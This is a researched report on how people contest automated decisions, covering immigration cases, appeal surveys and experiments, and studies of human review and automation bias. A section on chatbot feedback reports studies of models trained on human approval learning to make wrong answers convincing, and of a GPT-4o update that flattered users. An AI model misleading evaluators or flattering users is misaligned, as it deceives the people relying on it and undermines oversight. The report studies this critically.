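In the late 2010s, the UK made about three million immigration decisions a year and granted about 95% of them. If 1% of those grants had been wrong, the UK would have made about 28,500 wrong approvals a year.

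The selective labels problem applies here too. ICIBI's *An inspection of overstayers* notes that it is hard to prove that refusals work, but easier to see which groups of visa holders failed to leave on time. Overstaying is still imperfect evidence that a visa should have been refused, because the visitor may have met every requirement when the official granted it, and the inspectors found that the Home Office recorded overstaying inconsistently.

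Sampling is a more direct check. IRCC's impact assessment for a different sorting tool, which uses fixed rules rather than machine learning, describes a continuing check on whether officers make the same positive eligibility decisions (IRCC, 2023). This works best if officers receive a random selection of approved applications without knowing what the software concluded. Their decisions then give an estimate of how often the software approves people an officer would have refused.

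That would still not test the sorting, because an officer who knows that the software has labelled an application complex may read it more suspiciously. For the fixed-rule tool, IRCC trains officers to ignore the label and tells them in its manual that the groups do not indicate risk. A better test would be to label some applications at random and compare the refusal rates. The outside review of the visitor visa model dates from 2018, a year before Canada's directive on automated decisions took effect, and IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* acknowledges that the review does not cover everything in the directive.

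When a Canadian officer refuses an application, the applicant cannot appeal but can ask the Federal Court for permission to seek judicial review. The court then considers whether the refusal was reasonable, given the officer's reasons and the file. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an applicant for a work permit objected to the use of Chinook, a program that helps officers process applications in bulk. The court said that an officer had made the decision, and that whether the decision was reasonable did not depend on whether AI had been used. This approach lets a court correct a badly reasoned refusal but is unlikely to reveal whether software sent certain applicants to more sceptical officers.

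### Visas cancelled over English tests

Software has sometimes been used to accuse people who already held visas. In February 2014, a BBC programme showed organised cheating at British centres that ran an English test for student visas, with stand-ins taking the spoken part for other candidates. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American company behind the test, used voice recognition software to search its recordings for the same voice under several names. Two trained listeners then checked each match.

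The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported the results in 2019. Of roughly 58,500 tests taken between 2011 and 2014, ETS classed 58% as invalid, meaning it believed a stand-in had spoken, and 39% as questionable. The Home Office refused or cancelled the visas of people with invalid results. People with questionable results could generally try to prove their English in another test or an interview. By 2019, the government had forcibly removed about 2,500 people who had taken the test, and about 7,200 others had left.

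At first, many of the accused could appeal only from abroad, which was a serious obstacle for someone who needed a judge to hear them speak and decide whether to believe them. In 2017, the Court of Appeal held in *Ahsan* that an appeal from abroad was not an adequate remedy for such people if they could not give evidence properly from there. By then, many had left or found another route to the tribunal, usually by claiming that removal would breach their human rights.

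By early 2019, the tribunal had heard about 12,500 appeals from people involved in the affair, and about 3,600 (29%) had succeeded. This percentage doesn't show how many accusations were false, because judges allowed some appeals on other grounds, such as family life, and the figure leaves out people who had given up or gone home. A speech expert who advised the Home Office estimated that the rate of false matches was well under 1% once listeners had checked them.

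The expert's figure could be right and some accusations could still be false if ETS attached recordings to the wrong candidates. The listeners did not check for this, only whether two recordings contained the same voice. Some students who obtained their recording heard a stranger, which would happen if they had cheated or if the files had been mixed up. Another human check of the voices could not distinguish between these explanations.

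In 2022, the Upper Tribunal decided in *DK and RK* that the ETS evidence was strong enough to require an answer from the accused person, and it was not persuaded that mixed-up files were a serious problem. Most of the accusations may therefore have been correct. Investigators could have got a better idea of how many were wrong by auditing a random sample of a few hundred recordings, tracing them back to the test centres, interviewing the candidates and comparing their voices. This would have been much easier in 2014, before thousands of people had left.

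Winning an appeal helped only the person who brought it, who had often lost years of study by then. The Home Office did not reopen all the cancellations. In 2019, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised it for acting on the evidence too readily and doing too little to protect people who might be innocent.

### US student records ended after a database search

In spring 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used a much cruder method, running the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through a national crime database and getting roughly 6,400 matches. The government then terminated more than 4,700 records in SEVIS, the system it uses to track foreign students. The search was simple name matching rather than machine learning, and the decisions were not fully automated because officials chose to act on the results. But they relied on the search and a quick look at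 the matches instead of properly examining each student's case.

A match could be weak evidence of serious wrongdoing. The government terminated the SEVIS record of Akshar Patel, a student in Texas, over a reckless driving charge that prosecutors had dropped years earlier. Many students heard nothing from the government and learned of the termination from university staff who had noticed it in SEVIS. These students could no longer be sure they were allowed to study, work or remain in the country.

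Students had no ordinary way to appeal the terminations, so they filed more than 100 federal lawsuits within weeks. In dozens of these cases, judges ordered the government to restore the records temporarily. A name in a crime database is not among the grounds the rules list for ending a student's status, so the judges mostly did not need to establish what each student had done.

On 25 April 2025, the government announced that, while it wrote a new policy, it would restore the records it had ended solely because of the database search, including those of students who had not sued. In May, a federal judge in California barred the government nationwide from arresting students or ending their status on the same basis while the case continued.

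The students were in a much better position than the people accused of cheating in Britain. They could all make the same legal argument, whereas each test candidate had to dispute what was on a recording. Their universities noticed the terminations quickly, and most of the students were still in the country when the first judges ruled. ICE could also identify everyone affected from the list it had used, so it could undo the mistake without thousands of separate requests.

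The State Department had also revoked many of the students' visas, and restoring their records did not reinstate those visas. Students who had already left therefore needed a new visa to return. If a US consulate refused one, they generally could not challenge the refusal in court, because American judges rarely review such decisions.

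## Who asks for review and who does not: surveys and experiments

When the US government ended thousands of foreign students' records in 2025, many students found out only because university staff noticed. Someone refused by a lender or banned from a website usually has to notice the problem alone. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes three stages leading to a dispute. A person first realises that an experience has harmed them (naming), then holds someone responsible and believes that something might be done about it (blaming), and finally asks for a remedy (claiming).

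Their example is a shipyard worker who has installed insulation for ten years and gets out of breath. The worker names the harm by recognizing the breathlessness as an illness rather than a normal part of the job, blames the employer or the asbestos manufacturer, and then claims compensation.

Appeal records only cover people who reach the third stage. Felstiner and colleagues wrote that most people who drop out do so earlier, and suspected that social inequality affects who does. If so, free appeals and legal aid would mainly help people who already knew they had a grievance. Later research suggests the stages are less orderly. Hammerslev's *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases* draws on 572 articles that use or cite the framework, and stresses the influence of institutions and of the people someone talks to about a problem. The three stages are still a convenient way to sort the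 evidence.

### Noticing the harm

Naming is hard to study with a survey, because asking people whether a decision was wrong may first make them suspect that it was. Felstiner and colleagues suggested starting from documents where possible. For example, researchers could use loan contracts to identify house buyers with unfair loans, then find out which buyers knew their loans were unfair. The auditors who check American unemployment denials could similarly ask wrongly denied workers whether they had suspected a mistake before the auditor called.

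Without such data, the best evidence concerns how well people understand the notices they get. In *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) tested a new appeal form on r/pics, a picture-sharing Reddit community with over 29 million members. In a pilot, 34 banned users completed the form, and 11 of them said they did not know why they had been banned, although the ban message had given a reason. These users cared enough to appeal and complete the form, so others may have read the message even less carefully.

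In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after their posts were removed, and 37% did not understand why. In *What Do We Mean When We Talk About Transparency?*, Suzor, West and colleagues (2019) analysed 380 responses from people whom platforms had moderated, and called for clearer information about what a platform had decided and why.

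### Finding someone to blame

People often know that something bad has happened to them but think it is nobody's fault. For *Accessing Justice in the Contemporary USA* (2014), the sociologist Rebecca Sandefur asked residents of a middle-sized American city about problems with things such as debts, housing, insurance and benefits. They described more than half of these problems as bad luck, part of life or part of God's plan, and only 9% as legal. An automated decision can easily look like bad luck too, especially if the result is a high price or an unsuccessful job application.

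Content removals are different because the platform is an obvious party to blame. In a survey by Jhaver and colleagues, only 18% of users accepted that the removal was appropriate. Unless Reddit's moderators are wrong most of the time, many of the others felt wronged by a correct decision. Feeling wronged is therefore a poor guide to who was wronged, which weakens Shavell's argument for appeals.

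The same mismatch affects reports of harmful content. Arturo Bejar ran Facebook's user protection group until 2015. He told a US Senate subcommittee that well over 90% of the problems people reported at that time did not technically break the company's rules (*Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, 2023). In half of the cases that teenagers described as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked harmless to an outsider. A reviewer who checks such a report against the rules will reject it, and the teenager may conclude that reporting is pointless.

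Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, found in its *Online Nations Report 2025* (2025) that 26% of Black or Black British internet users thought it impossible to avoid harmful or offensive content online, a larger share than among all users. Someone who sees abuse as unavoidable recognizes the harm but has little reason to report it.

### Who appeals

In *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned*, West (2018) surveyed 519 social media users who had experienced content moderation; 230 (44%) had appealed and 245 (47%) had not. Platforms' own records imply much lower appeal rates, such as about 6% of actions at TikTok and 1% at YouTube. Much of the difference is probably due to recruitment. The respondents came through OnlineCensorship.org, a website where people could report that a platform had taken down their content, so they were unusually willing to complain.

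The survey is more useful for explaining why people do not pursue an appeal. Some expected no reply, and others did not know how to appeal. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) add in *Conceptualising Contestability* that some platforms offered no review, so part of the 47% may have had nothing to request. Many who did appeal had received no instructions, and some never heard back.

Many insured Americans do not know they have a right to appeal. KFF's *Survey of Consumer Experiences with Health Insurance* (2023) found that 60% of insured adults did not know they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 76% did not know which agency to ask for help. The Commonwealth Fund's *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers in the U.S.* (2024) reports that 45% of insured working-age adults had received a bill in the past year for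 care they thought should have been free or covered. Fewer than half of them challenged the bill, although they had already passed the first stage and arguably the second.

The most common reason for not challenging a bill was that people did not know they could. Younger people and those with low incomes were especially likely not to know. Nearly two in five of those who did challenge a bill said the insurer reduced or cancelled it. The others might have succeeded less often, since people with weaker cases may have been less inclined to try, but at that success rate a phone call would often have been worthwhile.

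Illness may be a further disadvantage. In KFF's survey, 67% of people in fair or poor health reported an insurance problem in the past year, compared with 56% of people in better health. People in worse health therefore tend to have more decisions to dispute, and they are likely to have less energy for disputing them. They don't necessarily appeal a smaller share, because they also have more at stake and see doctors who may appeal for them.

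Some of the clearest evidence on race comes from property tax. Many American counties use statistical models to estimate what each home is worth, and owners can appeal the result. In *The Assessment Gap* (2022), the economists Carlos Avenancio-León and Troup Howard found that Black and Hispanic homeowners pay 10% to 13% more property tax than white homeowners for the same public services. In Cook County, which includes Chicago, they were also less likely to appeal and less likely to win, and they got smaller reductions when they won, so appeals widened the gap. Good figures on language are harder to find, but a form available only in English, like the one on r/pics, could plausibly put off people who speak it as a second language.

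### Who flags harmful content

Surveys differ widely on how many people report harmful content. Ofcom's *Children's online experiences research report* (2026) and *Understanding and improving how children report online harm* (2025), by the online safety charity Internet Matters, both cover children in the UK. Bejar's testimony gives figures from a 2021 internal Instagram survey, and Quint et al. (2026) cite a figure for Germany.

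| Survey | People counted | Share who reported to the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram, according to Bejar | Users with a bad experience in the past week | 1% |
| Ofcom, late 2025 | Children aged 11–17 who met harmful content in the past four weeks | 12% |
| Internet Matters, 2025 | Children who had experienced harm online | 36% |
| German survey cited by Quint et al. | General population | 34% |

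The two higher figures count people who have reported something at some point. A child who saw 50 harmful posts and reported one would be among the 36%. Ofcom asked about one recent kind of harmful content, so its 12% is probably a better guide to how much of the harmful content children see gets reported. Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* (2025) shows that this figure had barely changed from 11% earlier in 2025, before new British child safety rules took effect.

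Instagram's 1% covers a wider range of experiences. According to internal slides from Instagram (2024) that became public in a court case, the company wanted to capture causes of bad experiences besides violations of its rules. In Bejar's account, 51% of users had a bad experience each week, 1% of those users reported the content, and 2% of those who reported it got it removed. Out of 10,000 users, 5,100 would have a bad experience, 51 would report the content and one would get it removed. Most of the other 5,099 probably saw nothing that broke Instagram's rules, so these figures measure how rarely reports help people rather than how often moderators miss violations.

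The survey's researchers first estimated that 24% of 13- to 15-year-olds had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, then revised the figure to 13%. Bejar (2023) explains in notes on the documents that the unadjusted tables covered only users who had already said they'd had a bad experience. Even 13% is a very large number of teenagers, and in 2023 Bejar could find no way for a minor to flag a conversation on Instagram as an unwanted sexual advance.

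Ofcom found that 87% of British 11- to 17-year-olds had heard of reporting tools, but the most common reason for not reporting, given by 27%, was not knowing how. Nearly half of the children who met harmful content ignored it or scrolled past. Of the 119 who had reported it, 86% found the tools easy to use, and 27% said the platform had removed the content. These figures suggest that about 3% of the children who met harmful content reported it and saw it removed. Internet Matters' *New report reveals 7 in 10 children experience harm online* found that four in ten children agreed that platforms do not respond to reports or take too long.

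People who report a lot are unusual. *Bystanders and Reporters* (Quint et al.) surveyed 699 people who had sent potentially illegal content to REspect!, a German organisation that passes such reports to platforms and the police, and compared them with 1,353 members of an online panel. The reporters were more likely to be men, better educated and politically much further to the left. In the previous year, 84% of them had signed a petition and half had attended a protest. Only about 5% of Germans have ever used such an organisation, and the survey was voluntary, so people who press the report button on Facebook may be more typical of the public.

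Only 18% of these reporters had flagged an attack on themselves, while 39% had flagged attacks on groups they did not belong to. Reports from outsiders help victims who are tired of reporting, and there are likely many of them. Ofcom's *Experiences of hateful content* (2026) found that 58% of adult internet users in the UK see online hate every week, and that 90% of LGBTQ+ adults had seen some in the past year. But reporting then depends on what politically active volunteers happen to see and care about. Abuse in a language with few speakers, or in a group that these volunteers never visit, could go unreported for years.

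### What happened when appealing took more effort

These surveys do not show whether the people who drop out had good cases. Atreja and colleagues came closest to answering this with a randomised experiment on r/pics from April to August 2022. Its volunteer moderators decide appeals against bans, and human moderators also issue bans, so the results do not come from a purely automated system.

When a banned user wrote to the moderators, software assigned the user at random to one of two processes. In the usual process, the message went straight to the moderators. In the other, a bot replied with a link to a form that asked users to state the rule behind the ban, describe their behaviour and say what they might do differently. They also had to pick which of five comments they thought the community should allow. Moderators saw the appeal only after the user had completed the form, which typically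 took just under five minutes.

| | Usual process | With the form |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that reached a moderator | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals that a moderator answered | 263 | 105 |
| Bans lifted | 48 | 42 |
| Bans lifted, as a share of appeals submitted | 11.0% | 9.5% |
| Bans lifted, as a share of appeals that reached a moderator | 11.0% | 32.1% |

The form reduced the number of appeals moderators had to review by 70%, and they lifted nearly as many bans as they would have without it. It worked somewhat like the fee in Shavell's theory, except that users spent effort instead of money. Of the 57 users whose first message was abusive, 52 gave up. The researchers also used the wording of 6,543 older appeals to predict each new appeal's chance of success, and users with a better predicted chance were more likely to finish the form.

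The success rate almost tripled among the appeals that moderators saw, but this was a selection effect, because the users and the bans were similar in both groups.

The experiment was too small to show that the form did no harm. The difference of 1.5 percentage points in successful appeals has a margin of error of about four points, so the form could have stopped up to half of the appeals that would otherwise have succeeded, or slightly increased their number. Although most abusive users gave up, 259 of the 311 people who dropped out had written nothing that the researchers' software rated as abusive. The researchers collected no demographic information, so they couldn't tell whether particular groups dropped out more.

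Lifting a ban is also different from correcting a mistake. The moderators wanted to see regret and an understanding of the rules, which makes sense if most banned users did something wrong. But a user banned by mistake would have had to fill in a form about how they might behave differently. A bank or benefits office that copied the form would be asking people who had done nothing wrong to admit fault.

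Everyone in the experiment had already written to the moderators at least once, so it provides no evidence about how many banned users never appealed, whether those users had good cases, or what would have persuaded them to write.

Extra steps don't always put people off. Bejar describes how Facebook redesigned its reporting questions for teenagers, asking in their own language what had happened and how they felt, then offering help. Among 13- and 14-year-olds who used the tool for bullying and harassment, the share who completed it rose from 11% to 82%, although the new version had more steps and covered more kinds of problem. This was not a randomised trial, and completing the questions may not lead to a removal. Still, teenagers seem to have put up with more questions once answering them was useful.

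### Trials of clearer notices, reminders and legal help

Few field trials have changed the notice of an adverse decision and then counted appeals. The closest evidence is about people who had left money unclaimed or might miss a court date.

In *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits* (2015), Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli worked with the US tax office to write to 35,050 people in California who seemed to qualify for a tax credit for low-paid workers but had not claimed it after a first notice. A second notice much like the first led 14% to claim, and a simpler one led 23% to do so. The simpler letter helped, but more than three-quarters of the people who got it still did not claim the money. Persuading people to appeal is harder because the agency has just turned them down.

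*Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court* (Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, 2020) examined court summonses for minor offences in New York City. A redesigned form, with the date and the consequences of missing it at the top, reduced missed court dates by 13%. Text messages, tested in a randomised trial, reduced them by 21%. Reminders would presumably also help people who intend to appeal but miss the deadline, though they can't do much for people who think the decision was right.

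Offering people help with an application can raise enrollment more than information alone. Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo studied 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who were probably eligible for food assistance but did not receive it (*Take-Up and Targeting*, 2019). Within nine months, 6% of those left alone had enrolled, compared with 11% of those given information and 18% of those also offered help with the application. But the additional people who enrolled were on average less needy than those who enrolled without prompting. If appeals work the same way, an agency that makes them easier will hear from more people but may not reach those its mistakes hurt most.

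The effect of legal help is harder to assess because lawyers choose their clients. The US Government Accountability Office (2017) found that people with a representative won disability benefits at hearings almost three times as often as people without one. Representatives in these cases are usually paid only if the claimant wins, so they have good reason to turn down weak cases.

*Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (2012), by James Greiner and Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak, reports a trial in which a student legal clinic at Harvard randomly chose which of 207 people with unemployment benefit appeals to offer representation. Roughly three-quarters won whether or not they received an offer, and the offer delayed the decision by about two weeks. Nearly half of those without an offer found a representative elsewhere, which would have hidden some of the benefit of having one. Representation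 may matter much more to people who would not otherwise have appealed, but the trial could not test that because all 207 had contacted the clinic themselves.

### Whether a right to review makes decisions seem fairer

The experiments only partly support the idea that people accept an unfavourable decision more readily if they can contest it. That idea may be one reason organisations offer human review.

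Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 people scenarios in which software decided on a loan. They varied whether the applicant received an explanation, whether a human oversaw the decision, and whether the applicant could contest it. People thought the procedure was fairer if the applicant could contest the decision, but human oversight made no detectable difference. This suggests that people care more about having a say than about knowing that a human oversaw the decision.

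Who conducts the review seems to matter. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons and three co-authors asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer, and they rated human review with participation as the fairest. One reason they gave was that it offered the best chance of a favourable result, so their apparent preference for fair procedure may partly be a wish to win.

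The benefit may disappear when people can't win. Atreja and colleagues describe an experiment by Kristen Vaccaro and others in which participants wrote appeals against a social media platform's decision in an invented scenario. The outcome stayed unfavourable whatever they wrote, and the researchers found no difference in how fair participants thought the appeal processes were. A real user who loses an appeal is in a similar position, with more at stake.

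All three experiments used hypothetical decisions. Even if the right to review makes people more satisfied, their satisfaction is weak evidence that the decisions are accurate. It could also reduce the number of requests, because people who trust the process may see less need to check the result.

### Flags on chatbot answers

Chatbots usually have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. A thumbs-down flags the answer, and developers use these ratings to find faults and sometimes to train their models. But users who ask about a medicine or a tax rule often ask because they don't know the answer, so it's hard for them to notice a mistake.

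*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) shows how training can make this worse. The researchers trained models on human approval and then asked people with limited time to judge the answers. On questions about long texts, training raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct by 24 percentage points, without making the model better at the task. The model had learned to make wrong answers more convincing, and people have no reason to flag an answer that has convinced them.

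People may also like an answer because its errors please them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

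The checks before release had a similar weakness. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. Users then complained, mostly by posting strange conversations on social media, where other people could see the problem.

Anthropic researchers have since found the same tendency in ordinary use. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might be distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or writing messages to a partner that the user sent unchanged. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more favourably than average. Ratings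 were worse than average when users seemed to have acted on the chatbot's advice or value judgements, which suggests that some regretted it. But users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably.

So users may give few thumbs-down ratings because the answers are accurate, because the mistakes are convincing, or because the answers flatter them. To find out which, someone other than the user must check a sample of answers, and that person must know the subject or have time to look things up.

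### Appeals written with AI

Chatbots and specialised services now draft fluent appeals against insurance denials, parking fines and account bans. They can also explain a notice and identify the rule that applies, so they could help with all three of Felstiner's stages. A patient who pastes in a denial letter and asks whether it looks right may discover a grievance they would otherwise have missed.

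The best data come from complaints about banks and other financial firms to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) that AI had helped write about 18% of the text in these complaints by late 2024. Use was slightly higher in areas with less education, which is encouraging if the aim is to help people who struggle with official letters. Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim examined more than 820,000 complaints and found that those probably written with AI were more likely to win some relief from the company. People who use AI may differ in other ways, but in Shin and Kim's experiments, AI editing made complaints more persuasive.

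Neither study measured whether AI made people more likely to complain. The 18% could all be people who would have written anyway, and a rise in complaints could have other causes, such as more fraud or better publicity. No published trial seems to have measured how AI help affects the number of people who request review of an automated decision.

AI probably also weakens the kind of filter that Atreja and colleagues tested. They chose open-ended questions because regret is harder to fake in writing than by ticking a box, but their experiment ended three months before ChatGPT's release. A banned user can now have a chatbot write a thoughtful apology in seconds, so the form would screen out fewer insincere appeals. It might also deter fewer people who find writing difficult.

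An agency could measure how AI help affects requests for review by offering a free AI drafting tool to a random half of the people it refuses. It could then audit some refusals in both halves to see whether the additional requests came from people it had wrongly refused.

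## How well mandatory human review works

An organisation can have someone check every decision before it takes effect, instead of waiting for people to object. The person affected then doesn't have to notice a mistake or know how to complain. But the reviewer has to notice it, usually among many correct decisions, and may wrongly change some of the correct ones.

### When checking every decision helps

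Let e be the software's error rate, d the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and f the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly change. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × d > (1 − e) × f.

Suppose software makes 100,000 decisions, 2% of them wrong, and reviewers correct half of the errors. That removes 1,000 mistakes. If the reviewers also wrongly change 2% of the 98,000 correct decisions, they add 1,960 new mistakes, and the organisation would have done better without review. To avoid adding more mistakes than they remove, they could wrongly change no more than about 1% of the correct decisions. If 10% of the software's decisions were wrong, that limit would rise to about 5.6%, so careless review does more damage as software improves.

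The formula counts all errors equally. An agency that considers a wrongful refusal much worse than a wrongful payment could reasonably accept more total errors if fewer were wrongful refusals.

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments. People working with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two working alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

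Adding a person to the AI raised accuracy by 17 percentage points for birds and lowered it by four for hotel reviews. Many organisations adopt software because they believe it decides better than their staff. Where that is true, a reviewer is least likely to help, unless the reviewer has information the software lacks.

### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 stress that officials remain free to disagree with the software, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that they all rely on people recognising when an algorithm is wrong, which people often cannot do.

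Police officers in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges erred in the other direction, often overruling an algorithm's recommendations to release defendants before trial. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The selective labels problem makes it hard to say how many of those detentions were mistakes, but unequal treatment at the same score is hard to defend as a correction of the algorithm.

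Green doubts the usual remedies. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check. Green is also skeptical of review on request, because it puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, and the reviewer they reach has the same weaknesses as any other.

Green's second objection is that a human reviewer makes a bad system easier to defend. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, and the technology companies also blamed human error. The officers should have checked more carefully, but their superiors had chosen to give them a tool that the chief acknowledged was wrong 96% of the time.

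Green would replace human oversight with "institutional oversight". Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the algorithm was. For the others, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision requires and how reliable the algorithm has proved. A reliable algorithm could make rule-bound decisions largely alone, and an unreliable one should have no part in decisions that need judgement. In the cases between, staff could use the algorithm only if experiments showed that they decided better with it than without it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve new surveillance technology.

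The people who approve the plan would have a difficult job. The Dutch parliament was supposed to oversee childcare benefits, but it kept receiving late and incorrect information. Green accepts that getting the public properly involved is an unsolved problem. Still, evidence from a trial would give a council a better basis for judgment than a promise that staff will use their discretion.

Other researchers have tried to specify when oversight can work. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, draws on two such proposals. Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that reviewers need a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the decision, real freedom to disagree, and intentions that suit the job. Laux (2023) assumes that reviewers will sometimes fail, and proposes rotating them, sharing decisions among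 several people and publishing tests of how well reviewers perform. Both proposals are largely compatible with Green, but they replace a general doubt about reviewers with conditions that an agency can check, though a reviewer who meets all four of Sterz's conditions may still miss an error.

A stronger reply is that much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will return to court, which a judge can't look up. How well judges use risk scores is therefore a poor guide to how well officials check facts they can find out, such as whether a claimant earned $1,000 in a particular fortnight.

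Reviewers did well in one field study. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use an algorithm's risk score when deciding which reports of child neglect and abuse to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, examined a period when a technical fault had produced some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones, even though overruling the tool could require a supervisor's approval. They had the details of each report and could see when a score didn't fit.

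### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers can plant wrong advice and measure how many of the errors people catch. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience. The last column below applies them to the 40 later mammograms, for which accepting every suggestion would have given 28 correct ratings.

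| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Expected correct ratings out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 24.7 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 25.7 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28.5 |

The very experienced radiologists caught nearly half of the errors, but they also changed some correct suggestions, so they would have been about as accurate as the supposed AI. The less experienced radiologists would have done better by accepting every suggestion. But a real product would presumably be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, and radiologists may take more care with real patients.

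A course on AI may not be enough to prevent this. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. According to NEJM Clinician, they were randomly assigned to receive either sound advice or advice with serious errors inserted, and about 70% consulted it. The group with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the other group scored 14 percentage points lower, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the gap measures the harm done by wrong advice compared with right advice, although AI-Rx treats it as the effect of using AI.

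*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a separate simulated study that compared how 223 health professionals performed with and without advice. Correct advice made them far more likely to decide accurately, while wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were alone. So some of those who received wrong advice would have got the case right without it.

Task design matters as well as training. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 American adults check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers randomly varied the quality of the first three suggestions, whether people had to correct the errors they flagged, and whether they could earn a bonus for accuracy. People who had to correct errors accepted more wrong figures. The bonus had no consistent effect. The best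 predictor of performance was a person's attitude to AI, measured a week earlier. Sceptics found errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, so they were not simply rejecting everything.

Reviewers may also be unable or unwilling to filter out discrimination. EDPS describes experiments that the EU's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from an AI that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Human review is a weak safeguard against discrimination if the reviewer thinks that discriminating benefits the employer.

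*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found more encouraging results in a simulated parole exercise, where people made fairer decisions with AI when they received explanations about fairness. The explanations improved how people used AI advice, but this doesn't establish whether people decide better than the AI would alone. The bird experiment is better evidence on that question.

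People also seem to do better when they give their own answer before seeing the AI's. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this order in an identification exercise with members of the US Military Academy and the general public. Automation bias, meaning that the person switched to a wrong answer the AI had suggested, occurred in 9.0% of the responses analysed from the academy group and 3.9% of those from the public. These rates can't be compared fairly with the mammogram results, which look worse, because the tasks were too different. Green also mentions experiments in which answering first improved results. However, the reviewer then has to do the whole task, which loses much of the time the software was meant to save.

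The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Many experiments may exaggerate it by paying people to make decisions they know and care little about. Of the studies collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. All four had experts do a task from their own field, and other studies with such experts found much weaker bias. But the radiologists were also experts at their task, and many still followed wrong suggestions. Expertise probably helps, but it can't be assumed to prevent automation bias.

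### Rare errors and the cost of looking for them

People find rare things harder to spot. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for particular objects in cluttered images, much as baggage screeners do. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If the same applies to case files, reviewers will catch a smaller share of the errors as the software improves, and the remaining errors may also be less obvious.

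Airports deal with this by inserting fictitious weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately telling screeners whether they noticed them. An agency could do the same by slipping wrong recommendations into the reviewers' queue and stopping them before they affect anyone. This would keep reviewers alert and show how many of the planted errors they catch. That figure might overstate how well they catch real errors, because invented ones can be easier to find.

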